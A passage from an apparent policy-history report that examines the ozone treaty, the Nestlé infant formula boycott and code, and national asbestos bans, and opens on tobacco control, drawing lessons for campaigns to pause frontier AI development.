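Governments had signed a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, two months before the British findings appeared. It committed them to little beyond research and "appropriate" measures. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve production and consumption of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze production of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

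The limits covered consumption so that a country could not meet its target simply by closing factories and importing CFCs. Haas (1992), in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons*, records the formula that American negotiators proposed:

consumption = production + imports − exports − amounts destroyed

A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20, exports 50 and destroys 10 has consumed 60 tonnes.

A 50% cut could not have saved the ozone layer, but members could tighten the treaty quickly. DeSombre considers this ability the treaty's most neglected feature. Most treaties bind a country to a new obligation only if it ratifies the change. Under the Protocol, a two-thirds majority can speed up the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers. The new timetable binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment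 that each country must ratify. Panels of scientists and engineers regularly advise members on what is necessary and feasible.

Members used these powers almost at once. According to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), they agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1 January 1996. Poorer countries had more time to comply.

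Trade limits discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and buying their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member therefore could not profit by supplying the markets that members had closed to their own producers. Andersen and colleagues attribute the treaty's early force partly to these barriers and partly to its membership, which included almost all the main producing and consuming countries. If the large producers had stayed out, the same barriers would have isolated the members instead. Multinational companies based in member countries also owned many of the factories that used CFCs in developing countries.

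Industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." In 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals in developing countries that use less than 0.3 kilograms of them per person. A committee of 14 countries oversees the fund. It rejected all the early work programmes as confused and overlapping, which surprised the agencies running the projects. Much of the money buys equipment and expertise from companies in richer countries, which gave those companies another reason to support the treaty.

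Each government chose how to meet its limits. The United States combined tradable production allowances with a tax:

tax = rate per pound × pounds sold × ozone-depletion potential

The ozone-depletion potential compares a chemical's effect with that of CFC-11, which counts as 1. The tax rate rose from $1.37 in 1990 to $5.35 by 1995, enough to triple the price of many of these chemicals and make expensive substitutes competitive. The tax also made smuggling profitable. Garages wanted cheap CFCs for older car air conditioners, and in some American ports only narcotics were smuggled in greater value. The supply of legal CFCs was shrinking so fast that the American government, under pressure from carmakers, asked DuPont to keep making them a year longer than it had planned.

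A more serious breach came to light in 2018, when atmospheric scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, even though countries had declared almost no production since 2010. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had been using the gas illegally. Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. A worldwide monitoring network detected the cheating because CFCs stay in the air for decades and anyone with the right instruments can measure them.

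Despite these problems, members had ended 99% of production of the chemicals under the treaty's control by 2017. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

### Company interest, scientists or public pressure

Maxwell and Briscoe give DuPont's commercial interest a central role, but they also think the treaty needed public alarm and scientific knowledge. The timing supports them, because DuPont had earned poor margins on CFCs since the late 1970s but still opposed new limits until 1986. Low profits explain why it could afford to change its position, but something else must have prompted the change that year. The most likely cause is the growing threat of regulation after the discovery of the ozone hole, together with the findings of the company's own scientists.

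Haas gives the main credit to an "epistemic community", political scientists' term for a network of experts, in this case atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, he argues that they succeeded mostly by influencing the American government and DuPont, whose actions then changed the choices open to everyone else. McFarland, who worked for DuPont and sat on the NASA panel, illustrates how such influence could work. American chemical companies also paid for the British research in Antarctica after the British government cut its funding in 1985.

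But ICI and Atochem could read the same studies, and both resisted controls during the negotiations. Companies seem to have acted on the scientific evidence sooner where a government was ready to regulate and they expected to do well under the rules. The scientists still mattered, since without them nobody would have known about the problem.

A direct effect of public pressure on DuPont's 1986 decision is harder to find. In Germany, Greenpeace began targeting the chemical company Hoechst in late 1987, and in April 1989 Hoechst promised to stop making CFCs by 1995. Falkner points out that the promise came before the campaign peaked that summer, and that CFCs made up only 0.5% of the company's turnover. But Hoechst wanted to avoid more bad publicity, so Greenpeace probably helped persuade a company already inclined to leave the business.

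The earlier campaign against sprays may have contributed more to the treaty than any protest in the 1980s. It helped bring about the 1978 ban, which reduced DuPont's profits and gave American companies a reason to want limits on their foreign rivals. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to let the EPA restrict any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. This gave the agency lasting power to act without proof of harm, much as the *Ethyl* ruling did for lead. Harrison credits protest with only 1–10 percentage points of the stricter world rules from 1990, but that estimate may leave out these delayed effects.

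### Whether the substitutes came first

One common explanation for the treaty's success is that substitutes were already available. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, an article in the *Natural Resources Journal*, lists them among its main sources. DeSombre calls the idea mistaken. As late as 1986 the Alliance said that fully satisfactory substitutes would not appear in the foreseeable future, and companies began serious development only when they expected limits. The answer differs between uses:

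| Use of CFCs | Before limits | After limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sprays | Cheaper propellants already on sale | Hydrocarbons and pumps |
| Cleaning electronics | Industry called CFCs essential | Water-based cleaning, a citrus-based solvent, or no cleaning |
| Refrigerators and air conditioners | Known candidates, but none ready to replace CFCs | HCFCs and HFCs, with hydrocarbons in some European refrigerators |

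Electronics makers had insisted they could not do without CFC-113, the solvent they used to clean circuit boards, and the American military required suppliers to use it. After the treaty, AT&T adopted a solvent derived from citrus fruit, and other firms redesigned their processes so the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. One company's environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall" and that his firm preferred to move at its own pace.

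Harrison's doubt that frontier AI has a substitute may therefore be less discouraging than it sounds, because an industry can change its view of what is possible once it expects a limit. But CFC users knew exactly what a replacement had to do, whereas nobody has yet specified a product that would provide the benefits of more capable AI without the capabilities that campaigners fear.

Regulation does not fully explain the pace of change either. The same treaty covered electronics and refrigeration, but refrigerator makers phased out CFCs much more slowly than electronics firms. Falkner attributes this partly to refrigerator makers' close relationship with the chemical companies, which encouraged them to wait for HFCs. Electronics firms did not depend on those suppliers and were used to changing their methods.

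In Germany, Greenpeace helped break that dependence by promoting a substitute itself. In 1992 it persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, and then helped market the design. The large German manufacturers campaigned against the design, then adopted it when customers showed interest. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German household market. They did not spread in the United States, where safety rules effectively kept them out and manufacturers had already invested in HFCs.

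## The Nestlé boycott and the code on infant formula marketing, 1974–1984 and after

The campaign over infant formula began in the same year as the one against aerosol sprays, but it won limits only on how companies promote their product, whereas governments eventually stopped the production of CFCs. Few campaigners wanted formula to disappear, because some mothers cannot breastfeed and others have to go out to work. They objected to companies pressing it on families who could not use it safely.

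By the 1960s formula sales were falling in rich countries, where families had fewer babies and more mothers favoured breastfeeding, so manufacturers turned to poorer countries. *Mortality from Nestlé’s Marketing of Infant Formula in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Anttila-Hughes, Fernald and colleagues, 2018) describes the methods that critics later attacked. Companies supplied hospitals with free or cheap formula, and "milk nurses", saleswomen in nurses' uniforms, handed it to new mothers. In 1969 Nestlé, the Swiss food company that led the market, told its investors that more births were taking place in "maternity hospitals where it is easier to reach mothers".

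### How formula harmed infants

Most formula sold in poor countries was powder. If a mother mixed it with unclean water, the bottle carried bacteria that cause diarrhoea, and a small infant can quickly die of the resulting dehydration. "Exporting Infant Malnutrition", an article in the activist magazine *Science for the People*, pointed out that many mothers had no refrigerator and could not read the instructions.

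Formula was also expensive. A United Nations advisory group estimated that feeding a six-month-old on it would take 23% of a family's income in Peru and 62% in Pakistan. Mothers made the powder last by adding too much water, which left their babies underfed. According to one report, 82% of mothers in Barbados made a four-day supply last five days to three weeks.

A mother who stops breastfeeding soon stops producing milk and finds it hard to start again, so a free tin of formula in the maternity ward could make her a customer for months. Her baby also lost the antibodies in breast milk, which protect against infection. After formula arrived in Chile, the share of children who were breastfed fell from 90% in 1960 to 10% in 1968, although other changes in women's lives may have contributed.

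### From a pamphlet to a boycott

Doctors had been warning about bottle-feeding in the colonies since the 1930s, and in the 1960s the nutrition expert Derrick Jelliffe coined the term "commerciogenic malnutrition" for malnutrition caused by marketing. The wider public heard about the problem in August 1973, when New Internationalist, a magazine on world poverty, interviewed specialists who accepted that some babies need a bottle. Early in 1974 the British charity War on Want published *The Baby Killer*, a pamphlet by Mike Muller that gave less attention to this exception. Swiss activists then translated the pamphlet into German as *Nestlé Kills Babies* and dropped the remaining qualifications.

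Nestlé sued the group for libel and won after two years, but the judge imposed only small fines and told the company to rethink how it promoted formula. The trial also kept the accusation in the news much longer than a pamphlet could have.

In 1977 an American group, the Infant Formula Action Committee (INFACT), called for a boycott of Nestlé. Several other companies sold formula in poor countries, but Nestlé had about 40% of the world market and had usually entered those countries first. It was also hard to pressure by other means. Church investors had been putting resolutions to the shareholders of American formula makers, but they could hardly do this with a Swiss company.

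Nestlé did not sell infant formula in the United States at the time, so American boycotters gave up its coffee and chocolate. People who boycotted aerosol sprays had refused the harmful product itself, but the mothers whom formula harmed could not easily do that, because many had stopped producing breast milk. The boycott instead threatened Nestlé's income in countries where shoppers could switch brands without hardship. This tactic needed a company with well-known products both there and where the mothers lived, and a head office that could change what its sales staff did abroad.

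Press coverage and pressure from health experts led to a US Senate hearing in May 1978, where Senator Edward Kennedy questioned a Nestlé executive about mothers mixing formula with unclean water. Jelliffe testified that formula caused 10 million infant deaths a year, which cannot have been right because about that many infants died of all causes worldwide. Officials at the American aid agency USAID and at UNICEF, the UN children's fund, put the toll nearer 1 million. The first serious attempt to measure it came four decades later. Unlike Kehoe's opponents in the dispute over lead, the campaigners won international rules without first having to prove how much harm formula did.

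### The code of 1981

In 1979 the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF invited governments, health bodies, campaigners and formula companies to a meeting, which led to the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes. WHO's member states adopted the code in May 1981 by 118 votes to 1. The United States cast the only vote against it, objecting that the code would interfere with free speech and trade.

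The code applies to formula, other products sold as replacements for breast milk, bottles and teats. Its main provisions are:

- Companies should not advertise these products to the public, give mothers samples or use discounts to attract buyers.
- Their marketing staff should not seek contact with pregnant women or mothers.
- Health facilities should not promote the products or use "milk nurses" whom companies pay.
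- Companies should not offer health workers money or gifts to promote the products, and should give them only scientific and factual information.
- Labels should state that breastfeeding is better, explain how to prepare formula and warn of the danger of preparing it wrongly. They should not carry pictures of babies or idealise bottle-feeding.

The code does not limit how much formula a company may make or sell. Its original text let companies donate formula to hospitals for infants who had to have it, but later resolutions closed this gap.

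The code is a recommendation, and it binds companies only in countries that choose to write it into law. But it also calls on companies to follow it whether or not a law requires them to, which helped the boycotters. Before 1981 Nestlé could treat their demands as the wishes of a pressure group, but afterwards they were asking it to follow rules that nearly every government present at the vote had approved. In countries without a law, lost sales were the only penalty Nestlé faced for breaking those rules.

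Nestlé refused for several years. In 1982 it set up and paid for an outside audit commission, chaired by former US Secretary of State Edmund Muskie, to investigate complaints. In 1984 it agreed to follow the code in its marketing, and the campaigners lifted the boycott. Evidence soon emerged that the company was still giving clinics free and cheap formula, and in 1988 several groups called for a new boycott, which continues today.

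The boycott's effect on Nestlé is clearer than its effect on the code. WHO's members had urged countries to review the promotion of baby foods as early as 1974, so some international guidance would probably have come without the boycott, though perhaps later and in weaker form. But in 1984 most of the poor countries where Nestlé sold formula had no law requiring it to change, and it is hard to find a reason other than the boycott for its promise to do so.

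The campaign also had no industry ally like DuPont. Breast milk costs families much less than formula, but no company makes it, so none stood to gain from the code.

### From code to national law

WHO's members have repeatedly called on governments to turn the code into binding law, according to *Breastfeeding and the International Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes*, a brief from the Global Breastfeeding Collective, which UNICEF and WHO lead. Every two years, WHO, UNICEF and the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), a campaign group, count the countries that have done so. By March 2026, 148 of 194 countries had put at least some of the code into law, two more than in 2024, and the other 46 had no legal measures, according to First Steps Nutrition Trust (2026), a British charity.

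Many of these laws are limited. WHO's *Breastfeeding for a sustainable start in life* (2026) explains how the count scores each country's law out of 100. Voluntary agreements with companies do not count as legal measures. The table combines the 2024 breakdown from Dairy Business MEA's *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations* (2024) with the 2026 report's figures for exclusive breastfeeding (feeding a baby only breast milk).

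| National law | Score | Countries, 2024 | Average exclusive breastfeeding, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantially aligned with the code | 75–100 | 33 | 54% |
| Moderately aligned | 50 to under 75 | 40 | 45% |
| Some provisions | Under 50 | 73 | 38% |
| No legal measures | – | 48 | 24% |

The last column suggests, but does not prove, that stronger laws cause more breastfeeding. Strict laws may be easier to pass where most mothers already breastfeed, and the countries also differ in income and working life. Rich countries, where the boycott had much of its support, have often done little at home. Britain scores 40, and most members of the European Union score 32.

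A law also needs someone to enforce it. Pakistan restricted formula promotion in 2002, but formula advertisements were still running on television and radio in November 2026, when a Senate committee told the broadcasting regulator to stop them (Khan, 2026, *Senate panel orders formula milk ad ban*). The regulator then banned them. Bottle-feeding had risen from 32% in 2006–07 to 48% in 2024, according to *A shield for infant health* (2026), an Express Tribune editorial that called for the ban to go further.

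Violations have continued elsewhere too. In 2019, Nestlé's own compliance report listed 107 violations in its operations worldwide. The same year, campaign groups found the company still comparing its formula favourably with breast milk in poorer countries. Companies also play on parents' worries. A 2023 series in the medical journal *The Lancet*, summarised by Medical Xpress (2023), noted that many mothers take crying and broken sleep as signs that they have too little milk, and so start using formula.

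Much of the marketing has moved online, where an advertisement from one country can easily reach parents in another. A study by WHO and UNICEF found that formula companies' promotions had reached over half of new parents, and over 90% in some countries, according to IBFAN. When WHO published its findings in 2022, the companies' trade association replied that its members obeyed the law wherever they operated, Taipei Times (2022) reported. That may well be true, but a company can obey a weak national law and still break the code.

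Fewer than 20% of countries explicitly ban promotion on digital platforms, according to the Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Regulating Digital Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes*. In May 2025 WHO's members passed a resolution, proposed by Brazil and Mexico, calling for stronger national rules on digital marketing. Governments still have to pass and enforce those rules, so it seems premature for Health Policy Watch's *Assembly Acts Against Digital Marketing of Infant Formula* to describe the resolution as closing a loophole. A review published a year later covered 62 studies and identified Nestlé more often than any other company as promoting its brands on social media.

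### Infant deaths after Nestlé entered a market

Anttila-Hughes and colleagues made the first rigorous estimate of the deaths that the campaigners had argued about. In the July 2023 revision of their study, they used Nestlé's annual reports to work out when it began selling formula in 18 countries, and compared them with 20 others in the same regions. Household surveys provided the births and deaths of 2.6 million infants. The basic calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, is:

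effect = change in infant death rate where Nestlé entered − change where it did not

Suppose infant deaths fell from 80 to 75 per 1,000 births in countries that Nestlé entered, but from 80 to 60 in the others. The estimated effect would be 15 extra deaths per 1,000 births, even though deaths fell in both groups. The researchers also compared children of the same mother born before and after Nestlé arrived, so lasting differences between families could not explain the result.

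Among households with unclean water, Nestlé's arrival raised infant deaths by 19.4 per 1,000 births, or 27%. The increase grew for about three years and then levelled off, and it was concentrated among mothers with little schooling. Households with clean water had no clear increase. The researchers attribute the additional deaths to unclean water rather than to the loss of breast milk in itself. This does little to excuse the companies, since breastfeeding would have kept infants from drinking the water.

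To estimate the total number of deaths, the researchers multiplied:

deaths = births × share of households with unclean water × 19.35 ÷ 1,000

The paper estimates that formula caused about 212,000 infant deaths in 1981, with a margin of error from 114,000 to 310,000. That figure is based on 53.8 million births in the poorer countries where Nestlé sold formula. The paper's estimate for 1960–2015 is nearly 11 million deaths.

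The 19.4 figure is better supported than those totals. It describes the first five years after Nestlé entered a market, and mostly leaves out countries where the company was already selling formula in 1966. The totals assume that the same effect applied in all of Nestlé's markets and lasted for decades. The surveys also could not show which infants had drunk formula. Other companies tended to enter the same markets as Nestlé, so their products may have caused some of the deaths.

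The estimate has also doubled since it was first published. The 2018 version, which Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quoted, covered 46 countries and put the increase at 9.4 deaths per 1,000 births. The revision used fewer countries and a newer statistical method. Both versions found that formula killed infants in homes without clean water, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

The researchers ran the calculation again for countries that Nestlé entered after its 1984 promise. Infant deaths in homes with unclean water still rose, by 12.4 per 1,000 births. That is lower than the earlier estimate of 19.4 but within its margin of error (about 10 to 28), so the promise may have made no difference. Nestlé may not have kept it, or selling formula where the water is unsafe may kill infants even without aggressive promotion. The researchers could not separate these explanations because Nestlé's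 product and its marketing arrived together.

### Limits on selling but not on making

World formula sales grew from $1.5 billion in 1978 to $55.6 billion in 2018. American consumer prices roughly quadrupled over that period, so sales grew more than ninefold after inflation. Sales might have grown faster without the code, but the code did not stop the industry from expanding.

Some activists had expected this. Science for the People's *Bottle Babies and Managed Mothers* warned that limits on promotion might treat only the symptoms. If the only problem was unethical selling, companies could answer that they were supplying a product mothers already wanted. The article's point holds up fairly well. Limiting production would still have been a poor remedy, because it would have raised the price of formula for infants who had no alternative, and formula was safe in homes with clean water.

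This is the biggest difference between formula and the AI systems that campaigners want to pause. The campaigners fear that a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous however its maker advertises it, and perhaps before anyone outside the company has used it. A company could obey a strict code on marketing chatbots while training a much stronger model. Nestlé's 1984 settlement left the company free to sell everything it made, so it is weak evidence that boycotts of AI products could halt training.

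Formula companies could also have changed the product. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues suggested in 2023 that companies sell formula ready-mixed with clean water or put chlorine tablets in the package, neither of which the code requires.

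## Asbestos bans and organised workers, 1964–2026

Many of the people whom asbestos harmed already belonged to trade unions, whereas the mothers who bought infant formula had no organisation of their own, so activists in richer countries did most of the campaigning for them. Asbestos is a cheap mineral whose fibres resist heat and fire, and manufacturers put it in about 3,000 products, from roofing sheets and brake linings to toasters. People who breathe in the fibres may develop asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that is nearly always fatal.

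Doctors first described asbestos disease in print in 1918, and American and Canadian insurers soon began refusing to cover asbestos workers, according to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*. In the early 1960s Irving Selikoff, a doctor at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, studied insulation workers, who handled asbestos on building sites. With their union's help, he and his colleagues traced 632 men who had entered the trade before 1943 and recorded their deaths and the causes through 1962. *Asbestos exposure and neoplasia* (1964) reported that 45 of the men had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with 6.6 expected at ordinary death rates. Cancers of the stomach, colon and rectum killed 29, compared with an expected 9.4. Other cancers killed 21, almost exactly the expected 20.5, which makes it less likely that the men were simply in poor health.

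In 1967 Selikoff began following all 17,800 members of the insulation workers' union in the United States and Canada (Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman). Insulators moved between employers, so no single company's records would have covered them. The union's membership list also let the researchers work without the employers' permission, whereas research on leaded petrol had depended for decades on an industry-funded laboratory.

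Good records did not guarantee a quick ban. Between 1988 and 1990, a labourers' union in New Zealand reviewed 86 members who had worked at one asbestos cement factory and found that 13 had died of mesothelioma, according to *Banning Asbestos in New Zealand, 1936–2016, an 80-Year Long Saga*. New Zealand did not ban asbestos imports until 2016.

### A slow disease and a cheap material

Mesothelioma usually appears 30 to 40 years after a person breathes in asbestos fibres. A factory could poison its workers for decades while most of them looked healthy, and many fell ill only after they had left. A ban also takes decades to show its full benefit. In 2005 a French Senate inquiry estimated that asbestos had killed 35,000 people in France between 1965 and 1995 and would kill another 60,000 to 100,000 over the next 20 to 25 years, even though the country had already stopped using it.

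The inquiry asked why France had acted so late. Britain had limited dust in asbestos factories in 1931, 46 years before France took its first precautions. The senators blamed the long delay between exposure and illness, doubts about whether low doses were harmful, and weak workplace health services. They added that most of those at risk were manual workers with no way to measure the danger. Unions often put jobs before health, especially when unemployment rose.

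### France bans asbestos after a second campaign

*Temporal Dynamics of Deinstitutionalization* (Peton and Blanc, 2021) traces the French dispute through archives and 27 interviews. The dispute began with two groups that had little in common. In 1974, workers at Amisol, an asbestos factory in Clermont-Ferrand, went on strike to save their jobs, without knowing what the dust could do to them. Staff at the Jussieu university campus in Paris found asbestos in their building, and a group around the scientist Henri Pézerat read the foreign research on cancer. By the time the academics contacted the Amisol workers, about ten had died. The academics helped the others demand medical care.

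Newspapers and television took up the story in 1976. The government responded by lowering the permitted dust levels and banning sprayed asbestos, first in housing and then in all buildings. These measures helped people, but they also ended the campaign. Pézerat later recalled that carrying on seemed pointless because nobody was listening any more.

From 1982 the Permanent Asbestos Committee (CPA) handled the issue. Its members included manufacturers, union representatives, doctors and officials, and it promoted "controlled use", arguing that workers could handle asbestos safely if they took precautions. The Senate inquiry concluded that the CPA was an industry lobby and had kept some of its young researchers unaware that substitutes existed. In 1994 two reporters from a consumer magazine began looking into asbestos by consulting an expert in their own building who sat on the CPA, and after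 three weeks they had found nothing to write about.

The second campaign started in the early 1990s, when a group of widows whose husbands had all taught at the same technical school went to court. Pézerat invited the British epidemiologist Julian Peto to present his forecast that asbestos would kill 10,000 people a year in Britain. A science magazine and a prime-time television programme then accused the industry of a cover-up, and the CPA dissolved in September 1995.

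In February 1996 campaigners in France founded Andeva, a national association of asbestos victims whose supporters included former Amisol workers. Victims filed civil and criminal complaints on 25 June. On 2 July the state medical research institute, INSERM, published a report estimating that asbestos cancer killed more than 2,000 people a year, according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Asbestos Profile*. The next day the government announced a ban, which took effect on 1 January 1997.

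Officials can hardly have prepared a national ban overnight, so the French government had probably decided before INSERM published its findings. The campaigners credit their own pressure. The timing supports their claim, because the main dangers had been public since the 1970s, while the scandal, the victims' association and the threat of prosecution were new. But the campaign may only have hastened the ban, since the European Union banned asbestos in all member states in 2005. If so, France's ban came about eight years sooner than it otherwise would have, or more if its example helped persuade the other countries.

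### Australia and Brazil

In Australia, members of several unions refused to handle asbestos. Such a refusal can stop work on a site the same day without a new law, but only where the union is strong. James Hardie, the country's largest maker of asbestos cement, stopped using asbestos in 1987. By the time Australian authorities agreed in 2001 to end the remaining uses, these were mostly in brake parts and gaskets, and no large domestic manufacturer still depended on them. The ban took effect on 31 December 2003.

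The best-known Australian campaign sought compensation after asbestos was already banned, so it cannot have caused the ban. In 2001 James Hardie had transferred its asbestos liabilities to a foundation with far too little money to cover them, and then moved its parent company to the Netherlands. Unions and victims marched and threatened to boycott the company's building products. Their most prominent spokesman was Bernie Banton, a former Hardie worker. A public inquiry confirmed the shortfall in 2004, and the company agreed to pay into a long-term fund. The campaign shows that organised victims could make a profitable company pay compensation.

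Brazil's campaigners faced an active asbestos industry. Former employees of an Eternit asbestos cement factory near São Paulo founded a victims' association, ABREA, in 1995, with help from a government labour inspector, Fernanda Giannasi. A federal law passed that year permitted controlled use of asbestos, so they turned to the states, and São Paulo passed a ban in 2007. The industry's defenders argued that federal law preempted the ban because a state could not forbid what federal law allowed. In 2017 the Supreme Federal Court upheld São Paulo's ban, ruled the federal permission unconstitutional, and extended the ban nationwide. Two years later the state of Goiás, home to Brazil's last asbestos mine, passed a law allowing the mine to keep producing for export.

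French campaigners frightened their national government, Australian unions acted first at the workplace, and Brazilian campaigners won in one state and then in court. In all three countries, campaigners could cite sick people who had worked in the same places and knew one another. Campaigners for an AI pause have no such group to organise, because the harm they fear has not happened yet.

### Canada's complaint to the World Trade Organization

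Canada exported most of the asbestos it mined, and in 1998 it challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It argued that France could have protected its workers through controlled use without closing its market. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, ruled for France.

Trade rules forbid countries from treating an imported product worse than a "like" domestic one. A lower panel had found asbestos and its substitutes alike because they did similar jobs. The Appellate Body ruled that a product's danger to health also counts, and that Canada had not proved the products alike. It also held that an exception for measures "necessary to protect human life or health" would have covered the ban in any case. Each country may choose how much risk it accepts, and France had chosen to stop the spread of asbestos disease. Controlled use was not a real alternative to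 the ban because it would have left some of that risk.

### The American ban and the "least burdensome" test

American law required the government to prove much more. The EPA started work on asbestos in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which DuPont had helped to draft. After reviewing more than 100 studies, it issued a rule in 1989 to ban almost all asbestos products in three stages. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, struck down the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

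The judges accepted that asbestos is toxic. Their main objection came from the wording of the Act, which told the EPA to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". The Act listed possible measures, from warning labels up to a total ban. As the court read it, the EPA had to start with the mildest measure and work out the costs and benefits of each one before it could move to the next. A ban was lawful only if:

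remaining risk under every milder rule > acceptable risk

Suppose a product kills 20 workers a year, the acceptable number is two, and tighter dust limits would reduce deaths to one. A ban would save that last life too, but it would fail the test because the dust limits already bring deaths below the acceptable number. The EPA had compared a total ban only with taking no further action, and the five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. It had not calculated how many lives milder rules would save, because it believed that no level of exposure was safe.

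The court also criticised the EPA's figures. The agency expected the rule to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450–800 million, or roughly $2–5 million a life. For asbestos pipe alone, the cost was $43–76 million a life. The EPA replied that it had counted lives saved only up to 2000 and that many more would follow. This was surely true, because asbestos disease takes decades to appear, but the judges said the agency should have estimated those later lives instead of leaving them as an unknown that could justify any cost.

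The EPA also argued that a ban would encourage companies to invent substitutes. The court agreed that this can happen, as it had with CFCs, but required a stronger case for banning products that had no substitute yet. It also faulted the agency for refusing to assess substitutes that might themselves cause cancer.

Fifteen years earlier, the *Ethyl* ruling on leaded petrol had let the EPA act on a smaller chance of harm if the harm would be severe. *Corrosion Proof Fittings* shows that proving a danger may not be enough if the law also requires the mildest adequate remedy. Under such a law, an agency that wanted an AI pause would have to show that safety tests, licences and liability could not reduce the risk enough, which would be very hard to do for systems that nobody has built.

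After its asbestos ban failed, the EPA never tried to ban another chemical under the original wording of the Toxic Substances Control Act. Rothschild (2024), in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, writes that people long considered the Act a dead letter. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs and, if it does, regulate the chemical enough to remove that risk. The agency still considers costs when choosing between measures. The main chemical industry association supported the reform, which also limited states' power to make their own rules.

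### The 2024 ban

In March 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban the remaining known uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type of raw asbestos that companies still imported. The rule covers filters for making chlorine, gaskets in chemical plants, and some brake parts, with deadlines ranging from months to years. It does not require owners to remove asbestos from existing buildings. In June 2025 the Trump administration said it would rewrite the rule, but dropped the plan a month later and then defended the ban in court.

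Chemical companies argued that the ban went too far, while the Steelworkers' union, firefighters and health groups argued that it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the first ban, dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). It ruled that no challenger had proved "standing", the right to sue because of one's own injury. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) explains why. The industry associations had not shown which companies were their members when they sued. The Steelworkers described thousands of workers at risk but did not name one. The firefighters cited data showing that their occupation has twice the usual rate of mesothelioma, but the judges still found the danger to them too speculative.

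The ban therefore remains in force, but the court did not decide whether the EPA had justified it. Two months earlier, the same court had thrown out a similar EPA rule on the solvent methylene chloride (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). Future bans under the Act could fail in the same way if a company with clear standing sues.

### Bans on a shrinking industry

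Asbestos use had usually fallen well before a country banned it. *Asbestos Consumption and Malignant Mesothelioma Mortality Trends in the Major User Countries* compares total use in 1973–1992 with that in the previous 20 years. The table combines some of that paper's figures with dates from the French health agency ANSES's *Asbestos* and from *Trends and the Economic Effect of Asbestos Bans* (Allen, Baez and colleagues, 2018).

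| Country | Use before the ban | National ban |
|---|---|---|
| France | Peaked in the 1970s; 1973–1992 total down 5% | 1997 |
| Britain | Peaked in 1960; 1973–1992 total down 56% | 1999 |
| Australia | 1973–1992 total down 23% | End of 2003 |
| South Korea | Peaked in the mid-1990s | 2009 |
| Brazil | Still among the ten largest users in 2013 | 2017 |
| United States | 1973–1992 total down 58% | 1989 ban struck down; chrysotile ban in 2024 |

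The French figure leaves out much of the decline because the later period includes the peak years. British use had fallen by three-quarters by 1985, 14 years before the ban. In the United States, use fell just as steeply without a general ban, as companies faced tighter workplace limits and thousands of injury suits. So in most of these countries, a ban ended an industry that warnings, rules and lawsuits had already shrunk. Workers and victims also contributed to that earlier decline, so measuring their success only from the ban understates it.

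Brazil is the main exception. In 2013 it was one of four countries that together produced 99% of the world's asbestos. Its ban shows that campaigners can win against an active industry, although they needed a court to strike down the federal law.

Bans may still speed up the decline in asbestos use. Allen and colleagues cite research finding that countries with bans cut use faster than others, though governments may also find it easier to pass a ban where use is already falling. Later declines have been faster. Britain took 25 years to fall from its peak to a quarter of that level, while Chile, which peaked in 1995, took four.

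Allen and colleagues also tested whether bans reduced national income. Using the same difference-in-differences method as the formula study, they found no statistically significant effect on economic growth. Their main estimate was a fall of 0.012 in the growth rate, presumably 1.2 percentage points a year. That would be a serious loss, but the data were too noisy to distinguish it from zero. The researchers also warn that asbestos was too small a part of most economies for national figures to reveal much. The result is even weaker evidence about the effect of restricting a large and growing industry such as AI.

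Job losses are clearer in local figures. After Quebec's last two asbestos mines closed in 2011, employment fell from 156,000 to 147,000 in one mining region and from 226,000 to about 219,000 in the other, while the rest of the province had no similar drop. Both regions recovered within two years. The provincial government had promised money to help them develop other industries, but Allen and colleagues could not tell whether that aid, or people moving in or out, explained the recovery.

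## Tobacco control from local smoking rules to a world treaty, 1964–2026

Most countries that banned asbestos did so after its use had fallen. Cigarettes stayed legal, but governments restricted them while tens of millions of people smoked every day. The best-known turning point came in 1964, when the US Surgeon General concluded in a report that smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies had prepared for such findings. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, they set up a research committee in 1954 with John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, who convinced them to fund science and use it to spread doubt.

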